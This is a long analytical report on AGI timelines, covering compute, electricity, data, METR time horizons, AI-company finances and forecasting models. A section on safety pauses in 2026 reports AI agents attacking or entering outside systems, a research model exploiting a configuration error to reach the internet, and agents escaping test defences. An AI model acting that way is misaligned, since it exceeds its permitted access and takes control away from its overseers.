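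This matters for research because companies can use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and serving models each take about a third of AI's electricity. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, but the share used to serve customers rises from a third to a half, its compute for training and experiments grows only 1.9-fold.

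Memory may be part of the shortage. In 2024 Epoch AI named high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the chips, as the main constraints on chip production. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one kind of ordinary computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. This is only rough evidence of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, since it comes from a personal blog and concerns a different product, but the same manufacturers make both. Alderson expects the shortage to ease in 2028, when new factories start large-scale production.

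### Electricity and grid connections

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run in 2030 by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. That is about 0.5% of the 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in the United States, but several times what the largest aluminium smelters use.

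The largest data centre Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every 13 months. At that pace, the largest site would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029, in time for the projected run. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a 2025 projection by Epoch AI that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if past trends continued. That is more than Epoch AI had estimated in an earlier study that a single site could get, so a company would have to spread the machine over several sites.

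Local delays in getting power are a bigger problem than the total national supply. Companies can build a gigawatt data centre in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025), but the most recent American power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took about five. A company may therefore have a finished building full of chips but no grid connection large enough to run them. SpaceXAI avoided this problem at its Colossus site by using mobile generators, and other companies can do the same if they are willing to pay. Epoch AI expected the power equipment for a large training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips, which is expensive but affordable for a company that has already bought them.

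### Training data

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of text and expected that amount to grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable total. Training compute can grow much faster than data because companies enlarge the model and the dataset together, and compute depends on the product of the two. Training a model ten times as large on ten times the data takes about 100 times the compute. This is why a 50-fold range in Epoch AI's data estimates corresponds to a more than 3,000-fold range in training compute.

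Reinforcement learning has since changed which data is scarce, because it needs tasks with checkable results, and more web text doesn't supply them. Companies can generate many such tasks for programming and mathematics, but doing so is much harder for work that takes months or that experts judge differently. A shortage of tasks for that kind of work would slow progress on the "messy" tasks where METR is least sure that AI is accelerating, even while benchmark scores kept rising.

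### The time that runs and experiments take

Training proceeds in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Larger models need more steps, and beyond a certain point, processing more data at each step hardly reduces the number of steps needed. Epoch AI estimates that these delays would cap a training run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, so they are unlikely to limit training before 2030.

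The limit on the length of a training run matters sooner. Runs have been getting about 20% longer each year, and Llama 3.1's took 72 days. Epoch AI doubts that they will ever exceed a year, because a company that trains for that long finishes with outdated methods. Suppose a company wants a model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods once training has begun. The best length for the run is about 11 months if chips and methods together improve threefold a year, and about five and a half months if they improve ninefold. So if AI speeds up research, companies will want shorter runs, and training compute will no longer grow through longer ones.

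Experiments take time as well. If a test takes two months, researchers can do only six in a row each year. More chips let them run more tests at once, but they still have to wait for the result of one test before using it to design the next.

### Which limit binds now

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. In late 2026, chips seem to be the tighter limit, though the evidence is indirect. Companies keep buying chips as fast as manufacturers can increase production, which would make little sense if they couldn't power them. They also ration customers' use of their models. Power supply determines where and when particular sites open, and it could still become the main limit later in the decade.

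Epoch AI also expects growth in the largest data centres to pause, with none much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 (about 1.1 million H100 equivalents) until the second half of 2027. Two sites with more than three times that capacity should then open around the end of that year and bring growth back to its trend. A company could link several sites in the meantime, but few do so today. The trend is rough because it is based on ten past record-holders, and simulated errors in the data gave growth rates from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year.

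### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay METR's trend. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that software progress depends on experiment compute rather than on labour. They use the same kind of growth equation as economists use for research labour, with experiment compute in its place. In the long run, software then grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, this gives

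growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if something grows fivefold a year, halving its growth rate makes it grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year. If ε, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

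To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so their differences mostly reflect compute. The horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families. ε was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives 2.8 times the horizon, though the largest models gained somewhat less. The researchers don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

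They then applied the equation to OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, which stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. If larger models gain less from extra compute, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

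Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year and so contributes less to growth than compute does. But the model leaves out AI that does research, which is the main reason people expect progress to accelerate. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast applies only if compute remains the bottleneck.

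The past year counts against some of these results. In the study's data for OpenAI, the horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate. If that were still true, compute would have to grow eightfold a year for the horizon to double every four months, and none of Epoch AI's measures has grown that fast. Something else must have contributed, such as AI's help with research or the shift of compute to reinforcement learning. The reported success on week-long tasks in November 2026 also came well before the dates projected in the study, which started from the old seven-month trend.

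A later slowdown matters less when the trend is faster. If the time horizon doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches one working month (about 167 hours) in May 2027, before OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow. A slowdown still matters a great deal for longer tasks, because reaching 2,000 hours, or a year of work, takes 7.4 doublings. The table assumes that compute growth halves on various dates, so each later doubling takes eight months instead of four.

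| Compute growth halves in | Months from February 2026 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| never | 30 | summer 2028 |
| January 2028 | 36 | early 2029 |
| January 2027 | 48 | early 2030 |
| February 2026 | 59 | January 2031 |

In a less drastic case, growth in compute for AI research slows from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales are growing. The doubling time for AI time horizons then rises from four months to seven, which is also METR's long-run figure.

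### How far software could make up the loss

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. If software has supplied two-thirds of progress and training compute the rest, halving the growth of compute slows overall progress by a sixth, and software would have to improve 1.25 times as fast to make up the difference. If software has supplied only half, it would have to improve 1.5 times as fast.

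That looks achievable, but experiments would get less compute too. If experiment compute also grew √5-fold a year instead of fivefold, researchers would have less than half as much after one year as they would otherwise have had, and a fifth as much after two. Under Greenblatt's formula, they would need to be 2.9 times as productive after one year, and 5.6 times after two, to make software improve 1.25 times as fast. With his lowest exponent on labour, those figures rise to about 14 and 90.

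Software could therefore offset a slowdown of a year or two if labour can replace experiments fairly well, but very little otherwise. A long slowdown is hard to offset in either case, because the compute shortfall grows every year and AI's help would have to keep growing with it.

Some efficiency gains come without faster research on models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A company that can serve its customers with fewer chips has more of them left for experiments.

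### Pauses for safety

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training because their agents had attacked or entered outside systems. These pauses were voluntary, but they limited progress just as a chip shortage would.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, then restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier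 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI now bars internet access during this training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower pause of several weeks, covering only the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

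These pauses probably had little direct effect on the dates of AGI forecasts. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, and neither stopped all of its research. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the second one ended. The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did, since the company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers. If that applied to everything the company ran, the same chips could do about 17% less work. At 2.5-fold growth a year, new chips would make up for that in less than two and a half months.

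Longer or more frequent interruptions are quite possible. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". During the second pause, it had agents test its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. More capable models may well find more. If companies or governments agreed to halve the pace of progress for two years, every milestone after that would be delayed by a year.

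Most forecasts still exclude deliberate slowdowns, largely because forecasters want to know how fast the technology could develop if companies kept trying to advance it. A slowdown also depends on accidents, elections and negotiations, which forecasters can't predict from capability trends. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation, along with investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy, among the most credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend before 2030.

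### From doing a task to doing the job

AI that could do a job may take years to replace the people who do it. Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence concern only feasibility, so even a correct one would not give the date when most people stop working.

Unreliability is one reason for the delay. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and someone needs an hour to check each result and redoes the failures. The average task then takes that person 2.6 hours instead of eight. If the agent succeeds half the time and checking takes four hours, the average is eight hours and the agent saves no time. Checking takes longest where mistakes are hard to see, as in much legal, medical and financial work.

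Employers also have to fit AI into their existing work. An agent may need access to customer records, permission to spend money, and an account of exceptions that staff know but have never written down. The employer must also decide who is responsible when the agent makes a mistake. AI laboratories have an unusual advantage because their own engineers can rebuild the tools around the agents. AI may therefore transform AI research well before it transforms insurance work, even if it is equally capable of both.

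There may also be too few chips to run AI everywhere at once. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce 500 million tokens a second when processing very long documents or programs. Some Apple engineers may reportedly use up to $300 of AI a day, which would buy about 25 million tokens from the open model Epoch AI studied. At that rate, the chips could support fewer than 2 million of the world's roughly 30 million engineers. With shorter documents, they could support about 21 million. Capacity has grown since, but a shortage would still raise prices and slow adoption.

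Automating physical work takes robots as well as software, and factories have to build the robots. Suppose manufacturers made a million capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year after that. They would still need almost seven years to make 100 million, far fewer than the billions of people who work. Forecasts that include physical jobs should therefore give later dates than forecasts about desk work, unless AI also greatly speeds up factory construction.

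## Evidence from finance

AI companies have increased their training compute several-fold a year, largely by spending more on it. This spending can't grow much faster than the economy forever, and investors will stop funding it even sooner unless revenue catches up. Once spending slows, compute will grow more slowly too, and so will capability, to the extent that it still depends on compute. This is a good reason to expect a slowdown eventually, but it doesn't help much in predicting when, because the timing depends on how much customers will pay for AI.

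### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet together spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

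The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their total will probably reach a trillion dollars. Bank of America forecasts up to $1,163 billion, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. If both figures cover the same four companies, spending would still grow fast, by roughly 40–60%, but more slowly than the 77% in 2026.

### Extending the trend to 2029

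Suppose the four companies spend $725 billion in 2026 and keep increasing it by 77% a year. In 2029 they would spend

$725 billion × 1.77³ ≈ $4.0 trillion

World output was $118 trillion last year, according to World Bank figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The four companies' spending would rise from 0.6% of last year's world output to 3.4%. If world output grew 5% a year in money terms, their spending would exceed it in 2036, so the trend must break well before then.

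Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. If spending accounts for 1.77-fold of that growth, the remaining 1.4-fold comes from more computing power per dollar. This split is approximate, since other companies buy chips too and some of the money goes on buildings. The table applies the same 1.4-fold improvement to slower growth in spending.

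| Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2029 | Share of last year's world output | Yearly growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $4.0 trillion | 3.4% | 2.5-fold |
| 60% | $3.0 trillion | 2.5% | 2.3-fold |
| 40% | $2.0 trillion | 1.7% | 2.0-fold |
| 20% | $1.3 trillion | 1.1% | 1.7-fold |
| none | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | 1.4-fold |

If spending stayed flat, the computing power that companies buy each year would double every two years instead of every nine months. Growth in the total in use would slow more gradually, because they would be adding newer chips to the ones they already had. If they retired none, the total would grow by about 85% in the first year and 65% in the second.

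In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, if time horizons double every four months while compute grows fivefold a year, they would double only about every 19 months once compute growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year. The model leaves out research done by AI. A forecaster who expects the current trend to last into the 2030s has to assume that spending will keep rising or that something else will drive progress instead.

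### From cash to borrowing

Until recently, the four companies could easily pay for all this out of their ordinary business. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations generated $401.7 billion in cash and they invested $257.4 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report on their accounts. In the same months of 2026, operating cash rose 24% to $498 billion, but investment rose 93% to $496.7 billion, leaving almost nothing over.

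By the third quarter, three of the four companies were spending more than they earned. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow (operating cash minus investment) of minus $45.2 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

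The companies are filling the gap with outside funding. LaC News24 reports that the four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. That equals about 44% of what the four invested, but it is a poor measure of how much of that investment was funded by debt, because it includes Oracle's bonds and leaves out other kinds of borrowing, and because companies also borrow for purposes other than building data centres. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

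Needing outside money makes the companies depend more on investors' patience. A company that funds its own data centres can ignore a bad week in the markets much more easily than one that must sell shares or bonds to finish them. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting these results, even though Google's cloud revenue had doubled and Amazon's had grown 39%. Part of the fall had other causes, such as slower growth in Google's search business.

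The four companies can probably afford to keep increasing their spending for another year or two. They remain very profitable, and Alphabet and Meta have already freed up money by stopping share buybacks, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. But those two can't free up more money this way, so if spending keeps growing several times as fast as cash from operations, the four companies will have to raise much more outside funding each year.

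### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

The cloud companies are building partly for AI developers, so their spending makes sense only if those developers can pay. Anthropic filed detailed accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from unnamed sources or from journalists' descriptions of investor presentations.

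| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $68 billion (four times the quarter) | $50 billion at the end of November |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Funds available at the end of September | $146.6 billion | more than $130 billion |
| Computing commitments to about 2030 | $447.5 billion | about $750 billion |

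Most of the Anthropic figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the commitments come from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Quarterly accounts are normally unaudited, but companies can face legal action over false statements in a share offering. For OpenAI, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the quarterly revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, gives the annualised revenue, funds and commitments. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites the Financial Times for the operating loss, which includes pay in shares. PYMNTS reports a lower figure, $10.9 billion.

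Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then returned to a loss. Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5 billion of computing that it had bought on short contracts, which cost far more than long ones. Of its $104 billion headline loss for the first nine months of the year, $94.3 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, so as the company became more valuable, the recorded cost of those notes rose, though no cash left the company.

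Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With so much left, the company is in no immediate danger of running out of money.

The Tribune reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose 382% in a year while its revenue rose 1,127%. Its spending on computing fell from about $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 58 cents a year later. This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies lose more money the more they sell.

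OpenAI's position is weaker. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina adds that a July presentation projected a total free cash flow of minus $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. This shortfall is more than twice what OpenAI had available at the end of September, so it will need much more outside money even if everything goes to plan. OpenAI has no credit rating from the main agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and it has already scaled back its latest funding round to $20 billion.

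### Is revenue slowing?

Revenue has beaten most forecasts so far, which is the main reply to the financial argument. People who thought in 2024 that the industry would soon run out of paying customers were wrong. But the latest figures are weaker. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same in November as in September, and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters could not verify the November figure.

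Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% a quarter, but even the lower rate would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Anthropic said in its filing that demand exceeded the computing it had available. Mowshowitz thinks its models had also fallen behind in practical use, and he expects growth to pick up again.

OpenAI's two flat months are more worrying, though two months is a short time. The Journal's sources largely blame the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released the model on 18 November, when most of the two months had passed. Customers may have moved to cheaper models or to Anthropic. Even so, OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

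Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to buying computing power on the assumption that their revenue will keep rising. Anthropic's commitments up to December 2030 average about $107 billion a year, roughly 1.6 times its current annualised revenue. Its revenue would pass that level within six months if it kept growing as it did in the third quarter. OpenAI's commitments average about $185 billion a year, 3.7 times its annualised revenue. Even if OpenAI's revenue tripled in 2027 as planned, it would fall well short of that amount.

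If OpenAI couldn't pay, other companies might suffer too. Oracle and Nvidia rely on it as a major customer, and lenders who lost money on one AI company would probably charge the others more. But a rival could buy or rent the chips cheaply, so one company's failure would slow the field much less than it slowed that company.

### What investors have been willing to fund

Anthropic's share offering tested whether investors would keep paying. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), although American share indexes were at seven-month lows. They later fell below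 the offer price, but by early December they were 45% above it.

So the strongest company could still raise plenty of money in a nervous market. The private investment is weaker evidence of confidence, because several investors sell chips or computing to Anthropic and will get some of their money back as sales.

Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion by its November update, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run until 2045. Long contracts like these make a sudden stop in spending less likely, because Anthropic has to pay even if its growth disappoints, but they would also make a failure worse.

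Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors are partly funding the acceleration that forecasters disagree about. Their investment doesn't show that they think acceleration is likely, because even a small chance of an enormous profit can make the bet attractive at the price.

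### How much revenue would justify the spending?

Google expects its servers to last six years. If everything the four companies bought for $725 billion in 2026 lasted that long, it would depreciate by about $120 billion a year. That is about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

If spending kept growing 77% a year, the four companies would spend $8.3 trillion from 2026 to 2029, and those assets would depreciate by about $1.4 trillion a year. To bring in that much annually by 2030, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to increase their combined revenue about 12-fold, or 85% a year for four years. Both have recently grown faster than that, but very few companies of their size have kept up such growth for four years.

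This calculation is crude and could be too low or too high. It leaves out electricity, staff and any return for investors, all of which raise the revenue needed. But the four companies also rent computing to thousands of other customers and use AI in their own products, and data-centre buildings last much longer than servers. The calculation is mainly useful for judging how long spending can keep growing rapidly. Revenue could plausibly support another year or two of this growth, but supporting it until 2030 would require AI to become one of the world's largest industries.

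That could happen if AI became able to do much of the work that people now do for wages. The financial argument is therefore partly circular. People who expect AGI soon expect revenue to grow enough to pay for the spending, while people who doubt that AGI is near expect the money to run out first. The argument is most persuasive against forecasts in which AI becomes very useful only after ten more years of rapid scaling, because investors would have to wait too long.

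### Why AI gets cheaper while the best AI gets more expensive

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the cost of running AI models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, they attribute a roughly threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

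But they also point out that much of the progress in the best scores came from using more expensive models. The two findings are consistent because the first is about the price of reaching a fixed score, while the second is about the price of reaching the best score, which keeps rising. Suppose an AI system does a task for $10 this year. Next year, the same quality of work costs between $1 and $2, and a new model can do a much harder task, but it is larger and works for far longer, so each attempt costs $50. Someone who always uses the best model then pays five times as much, even though the old task has become at least five times cheaper.

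Nolan reports that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts on new models and contract discounts. Its computing costs still rose because customers used its models more. Falling prices increase total revenue only if customers buy enough additional AI to more than make up for the lower price. If the price falls to a fifth, for example, they have to buy more than five times as much.

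Falling prices also matter for definitions of AGI that include cost. Suppose the first system that can do every job costs 100 times as much as human workers. If its price fell five- to tenfold each year, it would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of human labour in about one and a half to two years, and its cost would match human wages in two to three. An expensive first AGI would delay these milestones by a few years at most, if prices kept falling as fast for abilities at that level.

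### The dispute over longer thinking

Reasoning models improve partly by using more computation on each answer, which researchers call inference. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this makes recent progress harder to continue. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, but it pays for inference on every use. If a better answer requires 100 times as much inference, it costs 100 times as much each time.

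Ord also thinks training is a poor substitute for longer inference. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models to estimate that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as 100 times as much inference. Increases of that size are possible only while reinforcement learning takes a tiny share of training compute.

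Epoch AI expects the extra cost of inference to shrink quickly, because later models reach the same performance much more cheaply. Its *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of matching a given score had fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, an answer that needs 100 times as much inference would fall to the original price in about 14 months.

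That estimate is probably too optimistic for reasoning models. Epoch AI measured the price per token, but a reasoning model can use many times more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the whole test, which is closer to what a user pays. They found that this cost fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, it would take two to three years to cancel a 100-fold increase.

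Ord's argument also has a weakness, because his ratio comes from a few charts of early reasoning models and better training methods could change it. He is right that the newest abilities will often be expensive when they first appear, but Epoch AI is right that they seldom stay expensive. Ord's concern matters more for forecasting when AI can first do something, since companies may be unable to afford the inference needed to reach a new level, while the fall in price matters more for forecasting when AI will do it widely. Both matter for AI research, because a laboratory will pay a lot for one excellent idea but much less for each of the thousands of routine tasks its agents do every day.

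### Do the customers profit?

Most large companies already use AI in some way, so AI developers can't rely on new customers alone for another 12-fold rise in revenue. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), a survey of managers around the world, found that 88% of their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Only 39% of the managers reported any effect on their organisation's overall profit, and most of those attributed less than 5% of profit to AI.

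The gap between these two figures is a warning, but it could have several causes. A company that lets one department summarise documents counts as an AI user, although that is unlikely to change its profits. New tools can also cost money before they save any, and managers may not know which savings came from AI. Competition can also hide a benefit. If every accountancy firm uses AI to work faster and cuts its fees, the clients gain and the firms' profits stay the same. On the other hand, managers who have just bought AI have some reason to say it worked, so 39% may be too high.

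Anthropic says that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). That shows wide adoption, but $100,000 is less than many of these companies pay a single engineer. If 300 of them paid only that minimum, Anthropic would get $30 million for the year, less than 0.2% of its revenue for one quarter. Some must pay far more, but the figure doesn't show how many.

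Consumers could spend more on AI. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. If that share doubled and the new subscribers paid $20 a month, they would add about $24 billion a year. That would help OpenAI a lot, but revenue in the trillions would have to come mainly from employers, who would have to use AI for much larger parts of their work. Employers are unlikely to pay that much for long unless more of them find that AI raises their profits.

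## Models that combine the evidence into dates

Capability trends, economic theory and limits on chips and money are all evidence about when AGI will arrive, but none of them gives a date. To get one, a forecaster has to decide how much capability AGI needs, how fast capability is growing, and how that growth will change as AI does more of the research. The best-known models of this kind come from the AI Futures Project. In 2025 the project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them much earlier, partly because of new evidence and partly because it changed its assumptions.

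### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AGI would become affordable to train. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the method. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how many FLOP AGI would take, so Cotra made several guesses from biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then calculated when companies would have that much effective compute:

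years until AGI = log(compute needed ÷ compute used today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Her forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2022 she revised it to 2040.

The formula is very sensitive to the growth rate, so two forecasters who agree about what AGI requires could still give dates 20 years apart. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020, a trillion times what GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches that level in 2050. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, as more recent estimates suggest, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches it in 2030.

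According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was right on the main point, that progress would come from compute and could be measured in it, but her date was about 20 years too late. Her original model also left out the help AI would give to AI research. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, added that feedback, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that in his model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

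### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a story about the next few years with a choice of two endings. Its numerical forecasts are in appendices, as the podcast host Daniel Filan explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). One of them works roughly as Cotra's did, but uses METR's time horizon instead of compute. It extends the horizon trend until AI can handle tasks long enough to automate coding. It then assumes that AI speeds up research, so the later milestones follow quickly.

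This forecast also allowed the trend to steepen. In the version that drew the most criticism, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that this assumption largely determined the date, and that neither theory nor METR's data gave good reason to choose it.

To illustrate the problem, the table shows how many months an AI would need to reach a 2,000-hour horizon from three starting points if the first doubling takes four months.

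| Horizon today | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 67 | 33 |
| 15 minutes | 52 | 30 |
| 4 hours | 36 | 24 |

With a constant doubling time, an AI that starts with one-minute tasks becomes able to do a year's work more than two and a half years after one that starts with four-hour tasks. With the steepening curve, it gets there only nine months later, even though its starting tasks are 240 times shorter. The curve reaches infinity at month 40 from any starting point, so even an AI that could only do tasks lasting a millionth of a second would be able to do a year's work within 40 months. This means the forecast hardly depends on how good AI is today, so measurements of today's AI can't improve it much.

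Eli Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and changed the model, but he kept the possibility that the trend steepens. That is reasonable, since the trend has to steepen eventually if AI is to outperform people at tasks of every length. But we can't infer from this when it will start to steepen or how sharply, and the two curves are too close together in the first year for us to tell which one fits the data better.

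### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model with the AI Futures Model, which predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of this delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Newspapers treated the change as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the new model's forecast for superintelligence was 2034, and that Kokotajlo's own prediction was now "around 2030". Kokotajlo pointed out that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. His own date moved by about two years, less than the model's, so he evidently did not simply adopt the model's forecast.

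The table lists the two lead forecasters' medians since then. The milestone changes from row to row, so some of the differences in dates don't mean that a forecaster changed their mind. For example, a superhuman AI researcher normally comes after an automated coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Takeoff described in *AI 2027* | 2028 | | |
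| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | Less help expected from AI before coding is automated; progress slower than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 better than expected |
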